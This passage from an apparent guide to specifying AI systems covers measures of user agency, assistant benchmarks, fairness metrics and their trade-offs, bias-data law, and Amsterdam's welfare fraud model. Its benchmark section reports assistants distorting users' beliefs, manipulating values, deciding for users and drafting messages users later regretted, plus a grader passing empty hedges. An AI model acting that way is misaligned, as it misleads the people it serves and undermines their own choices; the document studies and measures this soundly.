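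That stability suits the scale's purpose, which is to capture people's general beliefs about themselves. It makes the scale a poor test of a product, because a score that hardly changes in two months is unlikely to react to a new version of a hiring tool. Researchers who study particular systems therefore write narrower questions. For *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, they based a six-item questionnaire on the scale. Other questionnaires ask about the system itself:

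- The Perceived Autonomy Scale, as used in *SHRIMP* (2026), a study of robot planning, has five statements, such as "The system let me do things my own way", rated from 1 to 5.
- The scales in *Technology evaluations are associated with psychological need satisfaction* measure satisfied and frustrated autonomy separately, for the interface, the task, the wider behaviour and the person's life. A recruiter might like the tool's buttons and still feel that it has taken over the job.
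- The survey in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) asks whether each feature of a creative tool increased, preserved or reduced the user's sense of agency. This helps a designer find the feature responsible.

These questionnaires suit recruiters better than applicants, because someone who never uses the hiring tool can't say much about whether it let them do things their own way.

Psychologists also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people cause something by a voluntary action, they tend to perceive the time between the action and its effect as shorter than it was. A researcher can ask them to estimate that time and treat a shorter estimate as a sign that they felt agency.

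*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) used this method in two experiments in which people instructed a computer to act for them. The time estimates suggested that participants felt agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome. When asked directly, however, participants judged that they had caused the outcome, provided that it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. Tapal and colleagues also report that direct and indirect measures often don't correlate. A product team that used only one kind of measure could reach the wrong conclusion, and direct questions are much easier to use than time estimates.

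### Feeling in control and being in control

No questionnaire can show whether people really have control, because people can feel in control when they aren't. Didion and colleagues mention gamblers who bet more when they start the bet themselves, although the odds are the same. The reverse also happens. In an earlier experiment they describe, people felt less agency when a computer gave them a lot of help, even if it helped them reach their goals.

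People's sense of their own responsibility can be accurate. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, calculated how much people aided by a classification system should contribute to the outcome. The predictions correlated strongly with both how much people contributed and how responsible they felt. Douer and Meyer conclude that when a system is far better than its user, the user's share of causal responsibility will be small, even if the user formally has a major role.

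In everyday use, people have less to check their impressions against. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Participants described gains in five areas: completing tasks, thinking clearly, managing emotions, dealing with other people and, least often, navigating institutions. Errors rarely deterred participants who felt they had gained agency. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised her an investor presentation, then failed to deliver it ten hours before the meeting. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had raised her from 60 to over 80 per cent of her potential.

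Beacock and colleagues warn that such feelings may not lead to material gains or lasting abilities. They can't settle this with a sample of daily users, which would leave out people who tried a chatbot and gave up. People with unpredictable lives and little support perceived the largest gains, and they may also have the most to lose from bad advice.

To measure actual control, a team has to change an input and observe the result. Testers could give recruiters the same invented application with opposite recommendations. If recruiters invite the applicant in 70 per cent of cases when the tool recommends it and in 20 per cent when it doesn't, the recommendation changes the result in at least half the cases, even though recruiters make the final decision. For applicants, the testers could correct a wrong entry in a profile and check whether the correction reaches the person who decides. For a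 single disputed case, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) offers measures of how much information the human added and how reasonable the action was.

### Testing AI assistants for agency support

An assistant such as a chatbot can affect people's agency through what it writes. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by acting in their environment. It tested 25 models on six behaviours that should support agency, using 500 simulated messages for each behaviour.

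| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for help but omits crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money or another ordinary benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
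| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

The language model GPT-4.1 wrote the messages and helped to select them. Another model, o3, then scored each response, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault. For example, an assistant lost seven points if it gave away the answer to a student who wanted only guidance.

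No company's models did best at everything. Anthropic's scored highest overall and on deferring important decisions (59.5 per cent), but lowest on avoiding value manipulation (25.1 per cent). Newer models weren't reliably better. Some Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 per cent on social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. These models are now old, so their scores show little about current assistants, but the drop suggests that teams should repeat such tests with every new model.

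Using a model as the judge makes it practical to run thousands of tests, but its scores have to be checked. Sturgeon and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement between pairs of judge models ranged from 0.72 to 0.80. The researchers also had 468 people assess 900 answers. The o3 model's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32.

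The judge was therefore closer to the average opinion than a typical person was. But the low human figure means that people don't share a clear idea of what supports agency, so there is no firm standard for the judge to match. Judge models may also agree with each other because they have the same blind spots. Each test is a single exchange in English, whereas dependence on an assistant probably develops over months. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the scores as a target.

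Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million real conversations from one week of December 2025 on Anthropic's Claude.ai. They looked for three ways an assistant might disempower someone: distorting the person's beliefs about reality, making moral judgements for them, and taking over actions that should express their values, such as writing a break-up message. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" for each of the three.

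Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe ratings, at 0.076 per cent of conversations. With 100 million conversations, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. The researchers found signs that the harm had actually happened less often, in 0.048 per cent of conversations for beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions.

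The actual rates of harm may be higher, because someone who regrets following advice may never return to say so. More than 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that always output "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Two of the study's four researchers work at Anthropic, and the company's models rated its own product, although the researchers published their prompts so that others can repeat the work elsewhere.

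If an employer adds a chatbot for applicants, its hiring team could test it with the same methods. Testers could simulate 200 rejected applicants, half of them with good grounds for an appeal, and count how often the chatbot talks them out of appealing. People should check a sample of the automated judge's verdicts, including enough chatbot failures to show whether the judge detects them.

### Whether a system should push back

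Agency is hardest to specify when people freely choose to give it up. In *HumanAgencyBench*, an assistant loses points for making an important decision for the user, even if the user has given a reason for wanting it to, such as being under stress. Sturgeon and colleagues reason that people who act on such a decision are less the source of their own actions.

An obvious objection is that this is paternalism, because it overrides people's choices for their own good. A tired adult who asks a chatbot to choose between two job offers has already chosen how to decide, just as people do when they leave a decision to a friend or a coin toss. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may prefer assistants with lower scores. An experienced user may want an immediate answer instead of a clarifying question, and some people don't think a relationship with a chatbot reduces their agency. Their benchmark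 also respects users' wishes unevenly, since under it an assistant should accept that someone values palindromes above money but not that they want it to decide whether they quit their job.

Sharma and colleagues offer a partial reply by distinguishing deference from disempowerment. In their view, deferring to an assistant is a problem only if it leads people to hold false beliefs, make judgements that aren't their own or act against their values. They also have evidence that people's preferences in the moment are a poor guide to whether a conversation is disempowering. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average, yet some who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Training on ratings may not correct this, since a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful,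 honest and harmless answers did not reliably favour the less disempowering ones.

The reply works better for people who later express regret than for everyone else. A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so a developer who calls a choice inauthentic may be imposing a view of how people should live. Sharma and colleagues see the same danger when an assistant substitutes its values for the user's, even if this is well intended.

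The reason a system needs for pushing back depends on how it does so. Correcting a factual error is easy to defend, because people need accurate information to pursue their own goals. Asking once whether someone wants to think a decision through takes a few seconds and leaves the choice with them. Refusing outright needs a stronger reason, such as an acute crisis, in which Sharma and colleagues put the person's safety first. To test the second approach, a team can check that the assistant raises the issue once and then does what the user asks. The test should also check whether the question is useful, because the automated grader in Sharma and colleagues' study sometimes passed an answer merely for adding a phrase like "but you know best".

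In hiring, limiting people's choices about automation can be paternalistic towards applicants but hardly towards recruiters. An applicant who understands the risks and still prefers a quick automated decision mainly risks their own chance of an interview, so the tool should explain the consequences once and then follow the applicant's choice where the law allows it. A recruiter who wants to accept every recommendation unread would risk other people's chances, so the employer can forbid this to protect applicants without being paternalistic.

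## Choosing a fairness measure and a threshold

Even if applicants can appeal the hiring tool's rejections, those from one group may still have worse odds of being selected than those from another. The specification doesn't limit such differences yet. To add a limit, the team first has to choose which difference to measure, because the same tool can be fair by one common measure and unfair by another.

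Suppose that a month's 6,000 applicants fall into two groups of 3,000, A and B, such as men and women. Applicants are "qualified" if they meet the written criteria for the job, and 1,800 people in group A and 1,200 in group B are qualified. The qualified share of all applicants is larger than in the oversight example, but the tool again makes 300 errors. In each group, it invites 95 per cent of the qualified applicants, and 95 per cent of its invitations go to qualified people.

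| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and invited (true positives, TP) | 1,710 | 1,140 |
| Qualified but rejected (false negatives, FN) | 90 | 60 |
| Unqualified but invited (false positives, FP) | 90 | 60 |
| Unqualified and rejected (true negatives, TN) | 1,110 | 1,740 |

### Four ways to compare groups

Four common measures use these counts:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
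|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 60% | 40% |
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 95% | 95% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 95% | 95% |

The tool treats the groups equally on two measures and unequally on the other two. Each measure rests on a different moral claim.

People who want equal selection rates think each group should receive opportunities in proportion to its share of applicants. Testers usually divide the lower rate by the higher one, which gives a selection rate ratio of 0.67 here. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers this measure well suited to employment and university admissions, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predicting who will reoffend.

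Requiring equal true positive rates means that qualified people should have the same chance of being selected whatever their group. Of the fairness measures, this one is closest to the main harm in hiring, which is rejecting someone who could do the job.

The case for equal false positive rates depends on what a "positive" is. In hiring, a positive is an invitation to interview, so a false positive gives an interview to someone who didn't merit one, which few people would consider a harm. The case is much stronger when a positive means an investigation or a longer sentence, because innocent people in every group should run the same risk of wrongful suspicion.

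Equal precision means that the same share of invited applicants is qualified in both groups. If 95 per cent of invited applicants in group A were qualified but only 80 per cent in group B, recruiters would have reason to trust group B's invitations less. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) argues that if the same score means different things in two groups, the person who uses it has an incentive to treat the groups differently.

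### Comparing individuals

A group average doesn't show how each person is treated, which is one reason to measure fairness for individuals instead. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) describes individual fairness as giving similar recommendations to people with similar characteristics. It is hard to decide who counts as similar. For example, someone has to decide whether ten years of work with a two-year break for childcare is equivalent to ten years without one.

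Counterfactual fairness means that a person would have received the same recommendation if they had belonged to the other group. It is based on the view that group membership should not cause the outcome. A simple test changes only the name on an application. A full test would also change anything else that would have been different in that person's life, such as a career break that a woman might not have taken had she been a man. The team needs a causal model of how gender affects careers to run the full test, and reasonable people will dispute that model.

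The simple test is still worth running because it takes little effort and uses invented applicants. But a tool that passes may ignore names and still mark people down for career breaks, so the team also needs a group measure.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova shows why a tool usually can't satisfy all these measures. Take a group of N people in which a share p is qualified (the base rate). The tool correctly invites p × N × TPR of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. For every correct invitation it makes (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Dividing the wrong invitations by the number of unqualified people, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

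FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

The false positive rate for group A is 0.6/0.4 × 0.05/0.95 × 0.95, or 7.5 per cent. For group B the first fraction becomes 0.4/0.6, and the result is 3.3 per cent. If two groups have equal precision and equal true positive rates but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are a tool that never invites an unqualified person and one that never invites a qualified person.

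The same counts give the selection rate, which equals p × TPR / precision. When two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the ratio of their selection rates equals the ratio of their base rates, 0.4/0.6.

The result explains a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct for the measures they used. In the data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision made some gap in error rates unavoidable. Chouldechova adds that this gap leads to unequal penalties if courts punish high-risk defendants more severely.

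Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores that express a probability, such as "70 per cent likely to be qualified". They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 70 per cent of people who score 70 per cent are qualified. The average score of qualified people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of unqualified people.

The proof takes only a few lines. Call the average score of qualified people y and that of unqualified people x. In a group with calibrated scores, the average score of all its members equals the share who are qualified:

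p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, and therefore x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

For group A, x = 1.5 × (1 − y), and for group B, x = 0.67 × (1 − y). Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the tool predicts perfectly. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and the conflict disappears. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if it is close to one of these two cases.

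Replacing the tool with recruiters wouldn't help, because the result applies to any way of producing scores. More data would help only if it made the predictions nearly perfect.

The theorems still allow some changes to improve several measures at once. If the tool found only 80 per cent of group B's qualified applicants, with the same precision, the selection rate ratio would be 0.56. Raising the true positive rate to 95 per cent would lift the ratio to 0.67, close the gap in true positive rates and slightly narrow the gap in false positive rates. A team should look for faults like this low true positive rate before it debates trade-offs.

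### What it costs to reach four-fifths

Under an American rule of thumb, the lower selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the higher one. For the hiring tool to meet this, group B's rate would have to rise from 40 to 48 per cent, which means 240 more invitations. The team could reach the same ratio by sending group A 300 fewer invitations. The ranges in the table depend on how well the tool picks the applicants whose recommendations change.

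| | Now | 240 more in group B | 300 fewer in group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate ratio | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| True positive rate, group A | 95% | 95% | 78–83% |
| True positive rate, group B | 95% | 95–100% | 95% |
| Precision, group A | 95% | 95% | 94–100% |
| Precision, group B | 95% | 79–83% | 95% |
| Wrong recommendations | 300 | 420–540 | 420–600 |

Only 60 qualified people in group B lack an invitation, so at least 180 of the 240 extra invitations would go to unqualified applicants. At an hour per interview, these would take the employer at least 180 hours a month. Cutting group A's invitations is worse, because at least 210 qualified people would lose an interview and nobody in group B would gain one.

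The law restricts how the team can add the invitations. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which can rule out the obvious method of lowering the cut-off for group B. In the EU, the Court of Justice has accepted some rules that favour women over equally qualified men, provided that each candidate is still assessed individually. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it rejected a rule that could favour a less qualified candidate. A team that wants to raise the ratio would therefore do better to check whether any criteria exclude people from group B for no good reason, and change those criteria for everyone.

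### Whether "qualified" can be trusted

All the measures except the selection rate depend on labels for who is qualified. If those labels are wrong more often for one group, the measures can make an unfair tool look fair.

Suppose one of the criteria is five years' uninterrupted experience, but interruptions make no difference to how well people do the job. As a result, 300 capable people in group B are wrongly labelled unqualified. If the tool invites them at the same 3.3 per cent rate as others with that label, it invites ten. Group B actually has 1,500 qualified applicants, and the tool invites 1,150 of them, so the true positive rate for the group is about 77 per cent, not the 95 per cent measured in the test.

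Historical decisions can cause the same problem. If past recruiters expected more of group B, a tool that learned from their decisions may copy the double standard, and a test that treats those decisions as correct will not detect it.

The selection rate doesn't use the label, so a low ratio can still indicate a possible problem, but it can't show whether the criteria are wrong or the groups really differ. The team has to investigate, for example by asking a panel to assess rejected applications from both groups without seeing names, or by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants. The employer can also check whether employees who meet a criterion do better in the job than employees who don't.

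Ionescu and colleagues give a medical example in which whether a correction helps depends on whether the records are accurate. Records may show less postpartum depression among women from ethnic minorities because fewer of them get screened, in which case raising their predicted risk would partly correct the error. But if a minority group's true rate is higher and the records are accurate, lowering its predicted risk towards the average would make doctors miss more cases.

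### Where thresholds come from

The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact". This isn't proof of illegal discrimination, since an employer can defend a selection procedure that is job-related and necessary for the business. Under the guidelines, the agencies can also act on a smaller difference if it is statistically and practically significant, so a ratio above 0.8 doesn't guarantee safety. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against such unintended effects, so an American team should check the current legal position.

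The rule is easy to calculate but has serious weaknesses as a pass mark:

- It takes no account of who gets the invitations. If the tool picked 1,440 people from group B at random, it would pass, although it would reject 624 of the group's 1,200 qualified applicants.
- It depends on which outcome the tester counts. If a tool invites 98 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of the other, the ratio is a comfortable 0.92, but the second group faces five times the rejection rate.
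- It ignores sample size. With 3,000 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce selection rates of 60 and 57 per cent, yet the ratio is 0.95. In small groups, a ratio below 0.8 can easily arise by chance.

EU non-discrimination law has no equivalent figure. Its directives prohibit direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. They also prohibit indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify such a rule if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women satisfied. The Court thought this gap didn't appear large enough on its face to show indirect discrimination, but added that a smaller gap could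 count if it persisted for a long time.

A selection rate ratio of 0.67 would probably oblige the employer to justify its criteria in a European court. A ratio of 0.85 that persisted for several years might too, so a European team can't assume that a ratio above 0.8 is legally safe.

Standards don't supply a fairness threshold. ISO/IEC TR 24027 is a technical report, which provides information but sets no requirements. According to *Operationalising AI bias standards* (Smith, 2023), it defines terms and 23 types of bias, and describes ways to assess and treat bias. The contents list from BIS, India's standards body, includes "requirements bias", a useful warning that a team can introduce bias when it writes the criteria, before it has any data.

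ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), a technical specification on treating unwanted bias, puts its clause on acceptance criteria in the part on starting a project, next to clauses on stakeholders' needs and data sources. A team that follows this order would set its pass mark before building the model, which is good practice. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the role of European standards bodies, notes that the European version is not a full standard either.

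The draft European standard on bias, prEN 18283, may eventually matter more. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German project entry, says work began in November 2024 and lists a 2026 draft. According to the European Parliament, the standard was still in development in October 2026. It is meant to contain requirements as well as measures, and its abstract includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The software company and the employer would thus help decide which differences count as unwanted, but applicants would not. The AI Act limits the companies' discretion because it covers bias that could lead to illegal discrimination, whatever their specification says.

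There is good reason for standards not to set a universal pass mark. If a standard required near-equality on every measure, any imperfect tool would fail when the groups' base rates differed substantially. If it used one measure for every purpose, it would have to treat a wrongful investigation like an undeserved job interview. A standard for hiring alone could be more specific, but writing it would require a political choice about what employers owe applicants.

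### Getting the data to test with

A tool that leaves out gender or ethnicity can still be unfair, because other inputs can stand in for them. Testers also need to know each person's group to compare results.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The duty applies especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, for example when the software company retrains the tool on decisions that recruiters made after seeing its recommendations.

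A company that builds on another firm's language model may not be able to inspect its training data. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, developed a set of compliance questions with an Italian bank and found that these information gaps can prevent a provider from collecting the evidence it needs. This makes it more important to test the finished tool's outputs by group, although such testing doesn't replace examining the data.

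Data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender, age and nationality are not among them, so the hiring team can compare men and women under the ordinary rules. The team needs a specific legal basis to compare ethnic groups, or disabled and non-disabled applicants.

The original AI Act gave one to providers of high-risk systems in Article 10(5). The July 2026 amendment, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, deleted that paragraph and created a new Article 4a. This also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. It allows them to process special categories "exceptionally", where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under six conditions:

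- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and the organisation protects privacy with state-of-the-art measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
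- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

The final text keeps the strict necessity test, as the EU's data protection bodies had asked in January 2026, according to National Law Review. The extension for deployers and other systems is a permission and creates no duty to look for bias, so an employer could decide not to collect ethnicity data and never learn that the tool disadvantages an ethnic group.

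For the hiring tool, the team should start with invented applications, which involve no real person's data. If these can't show how the tool treats real applicants, the employer could ask applicants for their ethnicity on a separate, voluntary form that recruiters never see. Because other parties may not have access to the answers, it is safest for the employer to run the software company's test itself and send the company only the totals for each group. People who leave the form blank may differ from those who complete it, so the employer should report how many answered.

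### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam followed most of the advice on fair AI and still ended up with a model it couldn't defend. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model and its results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from the same journalistic investigation, reports on the people involved.

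When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. In more than half of these investigations, they find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and save about €2.4 million a year.

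The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56 for investigation. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They were less able to fix the training label, which recorded whether an application had deserved investigation. That judgement was partly subjective, and over half of the training cases were labelled as deserving investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients.

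The first model gave these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

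The city chose the second measure, the "false positive share". It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought the last measure focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency.

The reason is sound, but the measure is flawed when base rates differ. The figures imply that 47 per cent of Dutch and 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of all applicants in each group, it would meet the city's standard. Yet a non-Dutch applicant who did not deserve investigation would have a 37 per cent chance of being flagged, against 28 per cent for a Dutch one. The false positive rate would have shown this difference. The two measures are nearly equal when very few applications deserve investigation, so the choice mattered more in the test data than it would in a normal year.

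The city then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without consequences for the applicants. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

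To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data, which means that they made some past cases count more than others. Ionescu and colleagues give the standard formula:

weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both

In the hiring example, half of the applicants belong to group A and half are qualified, so a quarter would be qualified members of group A if group and qualification were unrelated. The real share is 30 per cent, so each of them gets a weight of 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. Qualified members of group B get 1.25. Each group then has 1,500 qualified people in the weighted data. Amsterdam similarly gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to Western ones, and did the reverse for applicants who had not deserved it.

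Reweighting therefore pushes a model towards equal selection rates even when the developer wants to equalise errors. Ionescu and colleagues tested the effect on 3,000 simulated datasets with accurate labels. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases between groups, but when the group with the higher base rate was a minority, about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more cases in that group, an extra 82 per 10,000 members. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and the gap would not have noticed the extra missed cases. A team that reweights should report each group's error rates before and after.

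After the correction in Amsterdam, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and internal tests found the model 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. According to Lighthouse Reports, the gap in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged grew, and so did the existing bias against full-time parents. Reducing bias by one definition increased it by another in this case, but the theorems don't support Lighthouse Reports' claim that this will always happen.

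The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, 15 people who represent welfare recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that correcting for nationality could leave people with combined characteristics, such as migrant women, worse off.

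In *Researchworthiness*, its public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register, the city wrote that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city went ahead with a pilot of about three months in mid-2023, in which the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. It also increased the number of investigations, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

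Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants because the training data contained so many cases that deserved investigation. That would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias reversed. The reversal may be partly due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the men and 18.3 per cent of the women, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from just below zero to about 7 percentage points. With more wrongful flags, the same ratio would be stronger evidence of bias. The city could have decided before the pilot how many applications it needed and how large a gap would make it stop.

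In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objects that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found biased. Members of the Participation Council agree that the old process discriminates, but did not see this as a reason to add an algorithm. On the evidence, the city was right to stop, because the model had missed both its practical goals and its fairness goal and so had no benefit to justify the risk. Berkers's objection is still a valid criticism of what the city did next, because it has repeatedly postponed its promised report on bias among caseworkers.

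### Fairness requirements for the hiring tool

The hiring team could start with these four requirements:

| Requirement | Measure and threshold | If the tool fails |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people in each group shall have nearly the same chance of an invitation | True positive rates differ by at most 3 percentage points | The software company doesn't release the version |
| An invitation shall mean nearly the same in each group | Precision differs by at most 3 percentage points | The software company doesn't release the version |
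| The criteria shall not exclude one group without good reason | Selection rate ratio of at least 0.8 | The employer justifies or changes each criterion that causes the gap |
| Details that have nothing to do with the job shall not change a recommendation | At most 5 changes in 500 pairs of invented applications | The software company finds and removes the cause |

The tool in the example meets the first two and fails the third. The employer would then have to examine its criteria, but wouldn't have to send 240 more invitations. The list leaves out equal false positive rates because an undeserved interview does little harm, and the specification should record that reason. For a welfare model, the team would put equal false positive rates first.

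Testing the first requirement takes a lot of work because somebody has to judge who is qualified. Even if the test found no gap, the panel would need about 410 qualified people from each group for the 95 per cent interval to stay within 3 points. With the base rates in the example, it would have to assess around 1,700 applications to find them.

The employer should apply the group measures again to the recruiters' final decisions, since recruiters can add their own bias or remove some of the tool's. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a working public employment system, does this with five years of real decisions, comparing groups across the whole recruitment process. New York City's audit law for hiring tools also uses selection rate ratios but sets no minimum ratio.

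## Specifying diversity in data, access and participation

The hiring tool's fairness requirements compare two groups of 3,000 applicants. Many groups are far smaller, and some people never appear in the figures because they couldn't complete the application form. Guidelines file both problems under "diversity", a word that covers three separate requirements:

- Data coverage means that the training and test data include enough of the kinds of people the tool will assess.
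- Access means that people with different abilities and languages can use the interface.
- Participation means that different people help to design and test the tool.

A team needs separate measures for diversity in data, access and participation, because a company could consult widely and still train its tool on applications from one city. Lists of qualities often don't separate the three. *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues, 2020) groups avoidance of bias, accessibility and stakeholder participation together. Buscemi and colleagues derive a set of checks from the AI Act, and the only one under "inclusive design" is whether the system supports assistive technologies such as screen readers, so a company could pass it without ever speaking to a disabled person.

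### Data that cover the applicants

To measure coverage, a team first has to choose a reference population, the people its data should resemble. For the hiring tool, these are the people who will apply, not the country as a whole. Siebert and colleagues suggest comparing the development data with the data the system receives in use. Suppose people over 55 make up 1 per cent of the employer's applicants but 0.5 per cent of those in the training data. The coverage ratio for that group is 0.5 divided by 1, or 0.5. The team could require a ratio of at least 0.8 for every group and repeat the comparison each quarter.

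A good ratio doesn't guarantee that the data represents every group adequately. If 1% of applicants are over 55, a test set of 5,000 applications that matches the applicants exactly contains only 50 people over 55, so the team also needs a minimum number per group. The reference population may also have gaps. If blind people can't submit the form, they are missing from both the data and the applicants, and the ratio doesn't reveal their absence. Outside figures, such as the ages of people who already work in the occupation, can expose some of these gaps.

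Coverage makes differences in performance visible but doesn't remove them. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed a test of five commercial speech recognition systems with equal numbers of recordings from Black and white speakers. The systems made the most errors with Black men, followed by Black women, white men and white women. Teams therefore have to report results by group as well as count the people in each group, and not every team does. *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (Malik, Bano and Zowghi, 2025) surveyed 61 practitioners, of whom 54 per cent said their organisations sourced data from diverse demographics and 41 per cent said they ran bias audits.

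### When a group is small

Suppose that 60 of the month's 6,000 applicants are over 55 and the tool invites 24 of them, or 40 per cent. The highest rate for any age group is 60 per cent, so the over-55s would need a rate of 48 per cent to meet the four-fifths ratio. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for 24 out of 60 runs from about 29 to 53 per cent, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.88. That range includes 0.8, so one month's data isn't enough to tell whether the tool meets the rule.

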